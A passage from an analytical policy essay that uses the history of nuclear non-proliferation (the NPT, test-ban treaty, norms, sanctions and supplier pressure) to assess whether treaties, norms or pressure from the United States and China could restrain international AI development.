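A shallow treaty can also deepen. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began with partial cuts and grew into a near-total phase-out. Supporters of weak AI declarations often hope, reasonably, for something similar, but the summit texts have not moved in that direction. The Seoul ministers discussed thresholds for dangerous capabilities in 2024, and the New Delhi declaration of 2026 contains nothing like them.

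### Reassuring states that are hedging

A treaty whose members mostly had no plans to race could still influence an undecided state. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. According to Kaplow, most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too. In his account, a country that feels safe requires little compliance from others, whereas a threatened country with the means to build a bomb may want to see nearly everyone comply.

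Under these conditions, membership can spread quickly or stall. For example, one of ten followers might join a treaty regardless of what the others do, a second once one state had joined, a third once two had, and so on, up to a tenth that would join only after the other nine. Each accession would then prompt the next until all ten belonged. But if the state that required four members first required five instead, the treaty would stop growing at four members, even though the other nine states were exactly as willing to join as before.

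Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, tests the idea on decisions to join the NPT. He finds that states were more willing to join when the treaty looked effective, based on how many states belonged, how strong verification and enforcement were, and how well members had cooperated. American pressure, the usual explanation, has trouble accounting for when states joined, he argues. His finding about effectiveness contradicts a common belief among scholars that stricter agreements attract fewer members. If Kaplow is right, strict verification can attract hesitant states because it also applies to the neighbours they worry about.

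Two of his cases are Switzerland and Australia. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but announced that its parliament would not consider ratification until the treaty had enough support worldwide, which is close to a stated threshold. It ratified only in 1977. Australia is a less clear example. It signed in 1970 under a government that had wanted to keep a nuclear option, and it ratified in 1973, weeks after the opposition took office. Growing confidence in the treaty may have helped, but the change of government explains ratification at least as well.

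China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the NPT negotiations led to several secret studies in Japan of the nuclear option. Japanese officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others, or a Chinese build-up, could push Japan towards a bomb. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976, after deciding that it was best off under American nuclear protection. When Japan reconsidered in 1994 and 1995, a defence study rejected nuclear weapons, partly because a Japanese bomb might damage the non-proliferation system. The treaty seems to have mattered to Japan, though perhaps less than American protection.

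Kaplow also points to the 1990s, when 51 countries joined the NPT and no state began a new weapons programme. He suggests that the successes of the early 1990s, such as South Africa's disarmament, encouraged others. But the end of the Cold War gave many governments less reason to want nuclear weapons, which might have produced both trends even without the treaty.

This mechanism looks weaker for AI, mainly because most followers probably worry more about the leaders than about one another. Sweden's decision depended on West Germany, another state without nuclear weapons, and the NPT could bind both. A French or Japanese government that funds AI at home is more likely to worry about depending on American companies, or about Chinese power. Promises from 150 other states would do little to ease either worry. Kaplow's theory does not assume that every member's compliance is equally reassuring,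 and for most AI followers the leaders' compliance would matter most. Regional rivals, such as India and Pakistan or Saudi Arabia and Iran, may be exceptions if one came to see the other's AI as a military threat.

Reassurance also requires verification. Kaplow argues that an absence of known violations means little when cheating is hard to detect, because it might only reflect poor inspection. Members of an AI agreement without inspections would not know whether others were complying. Inspections might reveal violations, which would undermine reassurance and encourage other members to cheat.

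### Binding later governments

The best reason to seek early signatures from states that aren't racing is that a treaty could help restrain them later. A country with no AI ambitions today may have some in ten years, when it is richer or the technology is cheaper. It gives up very little by promising restraint now, but if a later government changes its mind, it will face a legal obligation, as some NPT members did, and perhaps inspectors and officials whose job is to uphold it.

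An AI obligation would have to last through much faster technical change. The NPT's central prohibition, on making or acquiring nuclear weapons, still means what it meant in 1968. A ban on AI training runs above a certain size might be obsolete within a few years if developers learned to get the same capability from less compute. A fixed term could help. The NPT initially had a 25-year term, partly to reassure states that doubted the nuclear powers would disarm, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. For AI, a term of about five years, with the technical limits open to revision throughout, seems more realistic, but a short term also gives a later government an early chance to leave.

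A signature does not usually bind a state to a treaty's terms until the state ratifies it, and many states never do. *Signed but Not Sealed*, a June 2026 Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examined 128 arms control agreements to find out why some have a large ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. In its data, the gap was 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The gap had no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification methods, procedures for handling violations and disputes, or whether an agreement had two parties or many. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

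Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains the gap, but they did not test this and rely on individual cases and earlier research. The United States needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, which they call the highest threshold among democracies. In China the obstacles seem to be strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. The longer ratification takes, the more likely a government is to fall before finishing it. In 2019 President Trump "unsigned" the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had never ratified.

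The study was produced at a two-day research event and has its own selection problem. A state that finds an agreement's inspections unacceptable will usually refuse to sign, so it never appears in the ratification gap. Negotiators also tend to remove provisions that important states would reject. Treaty design could therefore strongly influence who joins without this showing in the results. The finding is still a useful warning that a well-drafted AI treaty with many signatures may have little legal force.

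The Council of Europe convention already illustrates this. More than two years after it opened for signature, only one of its 21 signatories had ratified it. The NPT entered into force within 20 months of opening, with more than 40 ratifications.

### States that control supplies

Some states that will never build a frontier model make things that frontier developers depend on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and a single Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing such chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands would not be counted among the likely racers, but an agreement that united them could affect the states leading the race.

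Suppliers, however, have strong reasons to stay on good terms with a leader. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and cannot join most treaties, because few governments recognise it as a state. The Dutch firm earns much of its income by equipping factories whose main customers are American. They might well join the United States in restricting China but are unlikely to restrict the United States itself. Supplier restrictions would not require a large treaty either. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven supplier states formed a separate group and agreed on export controls.

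### Who must ratify before a treaty takes effect

To keep a treaty from binding only states that were never going to race, drafters can require particular states to ratify it before it takes effect. The Council of Europe's AI convention does not do this. It needs five ratifications from any states, as long as at least three are Council of Europe members, so Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia and Iceland would be enough.

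The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, went to the other extreme by requiring 44 named states to ratify it before it can take effect. The drafters chose states that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the negotiations, to include every country that might plausibly test a weapon. This rule also gave each of the 44 a veto. Thirty years later, nine of them are still not parties to the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nearly 180 other states have ratified, but they cannot use the treaty's on-site inspections because the treaty is not in force.

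The NPT had a more modest rule, requiring ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. The three named states all wanted the treaty because it mostly restrained other countries. France and China, the other two nuclear powers, did not join until 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

An AI treaty could instead take effect only once countries with a minimum share of world compute had ratified it, much as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change required ratification by countries with a minimum share of emissions. By Epoch AI's figures, this would be practical only for securing American ratification. Countries other than the United States together have about 28% of AI compute, so any higher threshold would make American ratification essential. Countries other than China together have about 90%, so the threshold would have to be above 90% to make China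 essential, and a few followers with a tenth of the world's compute between them could then block the treaty too.

Naming the two leaders would be simpler. It would also be much less risky than naming 44 states, at least in an agreement to limit the leaders' own AI development. Each leader would have a veto, but in practice each already has one, because neither is likely to accept such limits without the other.

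### Verdicts

A limitation agreement open to every state would attract mainly states that were never going to race, and it would achieve almost nothing unless both the United States and China joined. It makes sense to start with those two countries and add others later. Other states would become important at that stage because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. They mention that Meta withheld one of its models from the EU. If American and Chinese developers were under strict limits, any country with cheap electricity and no treaty obligations would be a possible refuge.

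The prospects are somewhat better for a non-proliferation agreement. Most members would still be states that were never going to race, but success would depend on perhaps 20 followers, some of which could probably either race or refrain. Nuclear history gives some reason to think that a treaty can restrain states like these. They would want something in return, most likely access to the leaders' AI, and some evidence that the leaders were limiting themselves. Without these, the agreement would most likely attract states that were never going to race, such as Fiji, but not potential racers such as France.

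Both leading AI states are most likely to join an agreement on shared safety standards, because neither would have to give up building AI. The danger is that the standards would only require what their companies already do. Neither the list of members nor a high compliance rate would reveal this. Better evidence that the agreement changed behavior would be a developer delaying a release, or running a costly test it would otherwise have skipped, because the agreement required it.

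## Could a norm against dangerous AI development hold governments back?

A norm is a shared belief about how a respectable government behaves. Norms need no inspectors and can influence governments that have signed no treaty, so if one kept states from building nuclear weapons, a similar norm for AI would be attractive. The nuclear evidence suggests that norms helped restrain some governments, mostly those with other reasons to hold back. An AI norm would start out weaker than the nuclear one. To slow the AI race, it would also have to influence the United States and China, which have the most to lose by holding back.

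### How the bomb lost its appeal

When France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, President de Gaulle responded, "Hurrah for France". In the 1990s, Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory, partly because keeping them would have made it an outcast. In his 1996 article on why states build the bomb, Scott Sagan used this contrast to argue that the NPT had changed what earned a country prestige, from acquiring nuclear weapons to joining the treaty.

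Governments can follow a norm for different reasons. Rublee, in *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, distinguishes persuasion, where leaders come to believe that they should not have nuclear weapons, from social conformity, where they still want the weapons but value the approval they get for forgoing them. Leaders may also follow a country they admire, which Rublee calls identification. *Nonproliferation Norms* applies these ideas to Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. A government that was persuaded will probably stay restrained when outside approval fades, but one that was only conforming may not.

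Eisaku Satō, Japan's prime minister from 1964 to 1972, seems to have conformed to the norm against nuclear weapons without being persuaded by it. He privately told American officials that Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. But in 1967 he publicly announced that Japan would not possess, make or host them, and he shared the 1974 Nobel Peace Prize. The United States had also promised to protect Japan, however, which could explain why he renounced them.

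Sweden shows how a norm can help domestic opponents of a weapons programme. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes a programme that aimed to build 100 tactical nuclear weapons and by 1955 lacked little except plutonium. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first favoured it. Inga Thorsson, who led the women's federation of Erlander's own party, campaigned against it, and unions and churches joined her. Erlander postponed the decision, arguing partly that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks between the superpowers. The delay gave opponents time to persuade the public. Support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, and opposition rose from 36% to 69%. This shift came before the NPT, so the treaty cannot have caused it.

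The norm against using nuclear weapons is separate from the norm against having them, and the evidence for it is better. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) argues that the norm against use developed against the American government's wishes. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues they had to "remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons, and for about five years he tried and failed to convince the public that small ones were much like any other weapon. His private complaints are unusually good evidence that the norm existed, because he did not believe in it himself.

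Voters may feel the taboo against using nuclear weapons less strongly than officials do. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using them and judged mainly by military usefulness. The taboo also did not stop the arms race. While it was forming, the United States was incorporating nuclear weapons into the plans of every branch of its armed forces. A norm limiting how states use AI could likewise fail to stop a race to build it.

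### Rival explanations of the same restraint

Hymans and Solingen, cited earlier among the pessimists, would explain these cases differently. Hymans argues that leaders want the bomb when they fear a foreign enemy and are also intensely proud of their nation's ability to stand up to it, a combination few leaders have. Solingen's argument about leaders who depend on open trade fits Japan, where a bomb would have endangered the exports and American goodwill that post-war governments needed.

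Almost any theory can explain why Sweden did not build nuclear weapons. Jonter reports that the United States cut the price of enriched uranium for power stations on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons, which made Sweden's own reactor design, suited to making plutonium, too expensive. The Swedish air force worried that a bomb would take money from its new fighter aircraft. The Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast* adds that leaders thought nuclear weapons would make Sweden a likelier target, and that the country could not afford them alongside a welfare state and strong conventional forces. Sources also disagree about whether Sweden received American security assurances. According to *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, it secretly received them in the 1960s. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government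 that it intended to help, though the Swedish military seems to have assumed it would.

Case studies alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because they can show that officials argued about a norm but not what those officials would have decided without it. By the mid-1960s, nearly every influence on Sweden favored giving up nuclear weapons, so removing any one of them might not have changed the decision. Cases where the norm conflicts with a state's security interests are more informative.

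The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons outright. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* compared 197 states and found that a state was more likely to commit if many others in its regional group had signed. This pressure worked only on states that already had commitments against nuclear weapons and saw no loss of security in joining, and not on states that had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's.

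European governments are now challenging the older norm against nuclear weapons. AMC Insights (2026), from a disarmament centre at Uppsala University, reports that Finland plans to drop its ban on hosting nuclear weapons and that Poland's prime minister has hinted at a Polish bomb. Sweden's defence minister has said the country should allow nuclear weapons on its soil in wartime. But in a January 2026 poll cited by OSW, 68% of Swedes opposed a Swedish bomb and 17% supported one, almost exactly the same as in 1965. The public norm has lasted sixty years, but leaders began to loosen their own position once American protection looked less certain.

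### The conditions that helped, and whether AI meets them

The nuclear norm had a clear dividing line, since a country either has exploded a nuclear device or has not, and others can usually tell. Tannenwald argues that people had to create this line, though it seems natural now. A UN commission helped in 1948 by putting atomic weapons in a new category, weapons of mass destruction, along with chemical and biological weapons.

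The line was much harder to see before a test explosion. In 1959 a committee of Sweden's governing party ruled out research aimed directly at making a bomb but allowed research on protection against one. Swedish scientists went on studying weapon designs under the label of protection research.

Frontier AI is more like the Swedish laboratory than the test site, because models improve by degrees and finding out whether one is dangerous takes many of the same skills as making it more capable. Inspectors could measure training compute against a limit, but any limit would be arbitrary. A ban on "superintelligence" would come closer to what people fear, but there is no agreed test for it.

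The nuclear norm also drew on a danger everyone knew about, but awareness alone was not enough. Shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American opinion did not turn against first use of nuclear weapons until the mid-1950s, when hydrogen bomb tests were scattering fallout around the world. By then, researchers had found radioactive strontium in milk products. The harm was measurable, and it reached people whose governments had no part in the arms race.

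Nothing comparable has settled the argument about AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that a nuclear-style norm could stigmatise unsafe AI, but describes a deep split among experts. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI scientist who left Google in 2023, warns that AI could take control from humans, whereas others see little hard evidence of a threat to human existence. McNamara adds that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes had. A government that wants to race can easily find a qualified scientist who says the danger is exaggerated, and its critics can just as easily claim that the scientist was paid to say so.

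Countries that renounced the bomb gave up few civilian benefits. Sweden, for example, kept its nuclear power industry and got cheaper fuel for it. A country that renounced frontier AI would lose much more, because the same model can write software, assist doctors and plan cyberattacks. It would also lose prestige. McNamara cites Vladimir Putin's prediction that whichever great power leads in AI will eventually dominate the global order. AI now carries roughly the prestige that the bomb did in 1960, when a French president could celebrate it.

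These conditions can change. Campaigners and diplomats built much of the norm against nuclear weapons, and they could try to build one against dangerous AI development. They would be more likely to succeed with a narrow prohibition than with one on frontier AI in general.

### The norms that exist so far

In the narrowest example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding meets the conditions well because the line is fairly clear, the danger is obvious, and neither country gives up a commercial product. It also requires very little, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine decide, and neither can check what the other does.

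A broader norm may be emerging. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Without a written definition, "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a long list of them.

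The most ambitious proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. This range of signatories makes it harder to dismiss the cause as belonging to one party. But signatures are weak evidence of influence. Tannenwald recounts that 500 million people signed a communist-backed petition against nuclear weapons in 1950, and both superpowers went on building them for decades.

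Most Americans favour restraint in AI development, at least in general terms. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 US adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the overall share at 63% in February. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries such as China.

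The share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast, 64%, is close to the 69% of Swedes who opposed a national bomb in 1965, but the comparison overstates the support AI campaigners have. Swedes were asked about one decision their parliament had to make, whereas an American who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs and have no view on a treaty. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even some leaders of frontier AI companies want a slowdown, and that President Trump has resisted one because China might gain an advantage. Polls of Americans also don't measure how much pressure China's leaders feel, and an American government that slowed down alone would be taking the risk Trump describes.

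### What AI companies did with their promises

A norm for AI would have to change what companies do, and there is some evidence on how they treat unenforced promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 firms agreed to eight voluntary White House commitments, including testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each firm's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

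The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a firm kept its promise, so a firm that kept it quietly would score the same as one that broke it. This matters most for promises to protect model weights, where firms have good reasons for secrecy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 firms scored zero.

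All 16 firms reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that counted as sharing information with the government. The seven firms that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments partly selected firms that were already inclined to comply rather than constraining them, as pessimists say of the NPT.

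The commitments were also vague. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, even after turning the text into yes-or-no questions. A company accused of breaking such a promise could usually interpret the wording in a way that meant it had complied. More precise commitments, with a duty to publish evidence, would make it easier to shame a company, though this study cannot show that shaming would work.

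### If the norm has to wait for a disaster

Many people expect governments to take AI risk seriously only after something goes badly wrong, and nuclear history partly supports this view. Fallout did more than expert warnings to turn the public against nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald credits the shock of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis with pushing the superpowers towards formal limits.

The nuclear precedent developed slowly, however. The ban on atmospheric testing came 18 years after Hiroshima and nine years after the hydrogen bomb test that set off the largest protests. World AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years, less than half the time between that hydrogen bomb test and the ban.

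Governments might also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. Suppose a terrorist group used a stolen model to attack a power grid. Governments might conclude that such models must not spread, which would help a non-proliferation agreement. They might equally decide that they needed better AI for defence, which would make a limitation agreement harder to reach. Tannenwald similarly argues that whether the nuclear taboo survived another use of nuclear weapons would depend heavily on who used them and how other states responded.

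Preparation could shorten the delay. When the protests began, the UN already treated nuclear weapons as a separate category, and scientists could measure the fallout. For AI, governments could set up incident reporting and draft a narrow prohibition now. This would help only if the first serious disaster were small enough to recover from, which nobody can guarantee.

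## Could the leading powers press other states into restraint?

Nuclear norms worked best on governments that already had other reasons to hold back. For many, one such reason was pressure from the United States or the Soviet Union, and some scholars think this pressure did more than the treaty itself. If they are right, the United States and China might be able to restrain states that are behind them in AI even without a strong norm. But such pressure cannot restrain the powers that apply it, and the nuclear record suggests that it works mainly on states that depend on a patron and have no other supplier.

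### Why two rivals enforced the same rule

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to combine two familiar accounts of the NPT. In one, the superpowers ran a cartel and forced other states to accept it. In the other, most states willingly gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In the model, the superpowers have to coerce a few determined states, but they can do so only because most others comply voluntarily.

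Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw some advantage in letting selected friends have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that France and China changed this, because both became more troublesome allies once they had the bomb. Arming friends also encouraged the rival to arm its own. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Coe points out that Kennedy worried Israel's reactor would lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with weapons.

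Invented numbers can illustrate the model. Suppose that when a superpower lets its allies arm, it gains 3 and its rival loses 3, but the superpower also loses 2 because armed allies are harder to lead. If it holds its allies back, it loses 0.5.

| What the superpowers do | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Both let their allies arm | −2 | −2 |
| Only the United States lets its allies arm | +1 | −3.5 |
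| Both hold their allies back | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each superpower is tempted to let its own allies arm while the other holds back, but the other would soon retaliate by arming its own allies. That would leave both with a payoff of −2, so both do better by policing their own side. This works only if few allies need policing. If policing five reluctant allies lowers a superpower's payoff by 0.5, or 0.1 per ally, then policing 30 would lower it by 3, and both superpowers would be better off if they stopped policing.

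Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden. They document it in the NPT negotiations and find further support in a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Unlike most earlier studies, they conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation.

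In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their account of the motive. He argues that Soviet leaders worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could devastate the other. On this view, joint pressure on other states came partly from a wider settlement. If Nuti is right, Washington and Beijing would probably need to settle some of their larger disputes before they could jointly restrain states that trail them in AI.

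### When Washington pressed, and when it did not

In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), Francis Gavin argues that the United States has tried since 1945 to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to friends as well as enemies, using tools including treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive military action. In an essay, *To Stem the Tide* (2015), he writes that the United States threatened West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan with pariah status or worse if they built the bomb, and protected them if they did not. He argues that its main motive was to keep its freedom of action, because even a weak country with nuclear weapons could limit what the United States did.

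*The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, describes how the United States won support for the NPT. Governments with close ties to the American-led order generally needed less persuasion, while others required stronger threats or larger rewards. Indonesia showed little interest in the treaty for most of the 1970s. That changed when it wanted nuclear power stations and found that exporters had tightened their rules. In 1978, a minister told parliament that ratification would lead to talks on nuclear aid. Japan's government obtained a renewed American promise of protection before parliament debated ratification. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988 under American pressure, after it bought Chinese missiles originally designed to carry nuclear warheads.

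But American pressure was less constant than Gavin's account suggests. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to press other countries to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His adviser Henry Kissinger secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 changed this policy. India had used material and technology that the United States and Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. Five days after the test, Kissinger ordered a review of American policy on the NPT. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses newly available documents to show that both suppliers then threatened to withhold nuclear supplies from states that had not ratified the NPT. American officials led Italy and Japan to believe that their access to fuel and technology depended on ratification. Canada explicitly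 made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. Italy, Japan and South Korea had all ratified by mid-1976.

Most scholars credit Washington with South Korea's ratification, but O'Mahoney credits Canada, which had no nuclear weapons. If he is right, a supplier does not have to be a superpower to apply this kind of pressure. His account also partly answers Kaplow's objection that American pressure cannot explain when states joined, because it shows that the pressure rose sharply after 1974.

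Other factors also influenced these governments, and three cases are too few to show how often supply threats worked. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that NPT members were, on average, no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear technology, as O'Mahoney acknowledges. Suppliers evidently often chose not to use their leverage.

### Threats that worked without being carried out

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the main effect of sanctions was to deter states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Once a programme had begun, sanctions succeeded in only three of the 22 cases in Miller's data (about 14%), but Miller argues that this figure hides the deterrent effect.

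In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Governments that relied on American trade, aid or troops then had good reason not to begin a nuclear weapons programme. Those that began one anyway mostly had little to lose, so they were the least likely to give in when sanctions came. If the threat deterred 15 dependent states and failed to stop five others, a study of imposed sanctions would record five failures and no successes.

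Miller tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. After 1976, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, whether or not he took NPT membership into account. Dependent states were often also under American protection, which gave them less need for a bomb. Comparing the periods before and after the new laws helps separate the effect of the laws from the effect of protection, because much of that protection predated them.

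South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the laws passed, which may explain why later threats could still change their minds. Taiwan already belonged to the NPT when the IAEA found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium accounts in 1976. Taiwan was also seeking technology to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The American ambassador threatened to cut off nuclear, military and economic assistance, and Taiwan stopped. South Korea also abandoned its programme under American pressure. The Soviet Union offered neither country a replacement for the support Washington might withdraw.

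The reviewers in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues generally find Miller persuasive, but several doubt that the laws alone explain the change. Julia Macdonald notes that nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls in the same years. Fuhrmann suggests that the NPT's entry into force in 1970 may account for some of the effect. Jayita Sarkar argues that American economic power was declining in the 1970s, so sanctions would have hurt allies in Europe and Japan less than Miller assumes. Miller's explanation for the low success rate is convincing, but the number of programmes that sanctions prevented is still very uncertain.

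Miller also argues that rewards work less well than sanctions. Coe replies that the rewards offered to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to get them anyway. An offer of help gives a government little reason to change course unless it believes it will lose the help if it refuses.

### When the patron needed something else

Pressure can easily fail, as it did with Pakistan. American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 did not stop its nuclear programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that it would set aside its objections "for the time being". Pakistan received military aid and went on to build the bomb.

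The Soviet Union made similar exceptions. According to research by Balazs Szalontai that Nuti cites, it did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. Sarkar adds that President Carter used waivers to keep supplying India with American nuclear fuel, despite a 1978 law meant to tighten controls.

For pressure to work, therefore, the country had to depend on its patron and have no other supplier, and the patron had to care more about non-proliferation than about whatever else it wanted from the country.

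### What Washington and Beijing could withhold

Many AI followers depend heavily on the United States, and some also depend on China.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its companies design most leading AI chips, and the government licenses exports | Makes its own, but has far fewer to spare |
| Cloud and models | Its companies can refuse foreign customers | Its companies can also refuse, but they publish the weights of many strong models |
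| Investment | Technology companies build data centres abroad | State lenders and companies build networks and data centres abroad |
| Security | Alliances, arms and intelligence | Arms sales, but few formal alliances |
| Other supplies | Chip-design software and some chip-making equipment | Most of the world's refined rare-earth metals |

The United Arab Emirates has already responded to this kind of leverage. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a move towards American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. But the aim was to keep China out, and nobody asked G42 to give up building advanced AI.

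The Biden administration came closer to a general system of conditions with its "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025. The rule gave close allies easy access to chips, capped sales to most other countries, and offered larger amounts to buyers that met security standards. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

Trump's policy has been to sell more American AI technology abroad. A July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, created a programme to market complete packages of American chips, models and software to other countries. *America's AI Action Plan*, published the same month, warned that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to rivals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000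 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that they accept security and reporting requirements.

Under these policies, the United States uses its leverage to win customers and exclude China, but does not ask buyers to limit their own AI. Nuclear suppliers acted similarly before India's test, when they shared civilian technology to gain influence and rarely insisted on NPT membership.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would attach different conditions to the same supplies. A follower that joined and regulated frontier AI at home could expect chips and a share of the benefits, but one that refused would struggle to get enough chips to train a frontier model. Canada gave Italy and South Korea a similar choice.

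The reward for joining an AI agreement may be less attractive than its nuclear equivalent. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, proposed in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that members get easier access to powerful models for peaceful uses. But Robichaud pointed out in the same article that it was unclear why the market would not provide the benefits of AI anyway. The IAEA helped countries develop nuclear industries that were expensive and difficult to build, whereas AI companies are eager to sell to almost anyone.

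Coe's argument about rewards suggests that the offer would matter only if the leaders refused to sell to governments that rejected the conditions, which would lose their companies money. Nuclear exporters faced the same problem. Sarkar notes that supplier governments and their firms were so keen to sell in the 1970s and 1980s that Washington struggled to control the trade.

### Would the leaders want to press?

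The leaders also have less reason to stop a follower from building frontier AI than the superpowers had to stop a new nuclear state. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much stronger country, but a general-purpose model somewhat behind the best ones gives its owner no comparable protection. The leader may also have made money by selling the follower its chips. An American president might prefer a French or Emirati model trained on American chips to one that relied on China.

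Joint pressure is more plausible against a narrower danger. A model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon would threaten both the United States and China, whichever country had built it. Each could press its own partners to keep such models secure without the two agreeing on who should lead in AI. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, both would gain from a rule requiring this security, and few governments would need much coercion to comply.

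Even if the leading powers pressed other states into restraint, they would still be free to race each other. Like the nuclear superpowers, they have no patron that could make them stop. Whether they would restrain each other is a separate problem, and controlling other states could make racing more attractive by removing possible competitors. Pressure on other states therefore suits a non-proliferation agreement but does little for a limitation agreement.

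### What happens when suppliers compete

Gibbons and Stephen Herzog argued in 2021 that the nuclear regime would probably weaken as power spread among the United States, China and Russia. They say the regime has relied on wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and a sense of fairness. The United States did much to sustain the first three through its leadership, and the Soviet Union helped or at least did not obstruct it. When several powers compete, a smaller state can turn to one for what another refuses to provide.

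The United States presses countries to accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement, when negotiating nuclear supply deals. But Russia agreed to finance and build power stations in Egypt and Belarus, neither of which had accepted the protocol. After North Korea left the NPT, Washington proposed stricter rules for leaving the treaty, but China and Russia showed little interest.

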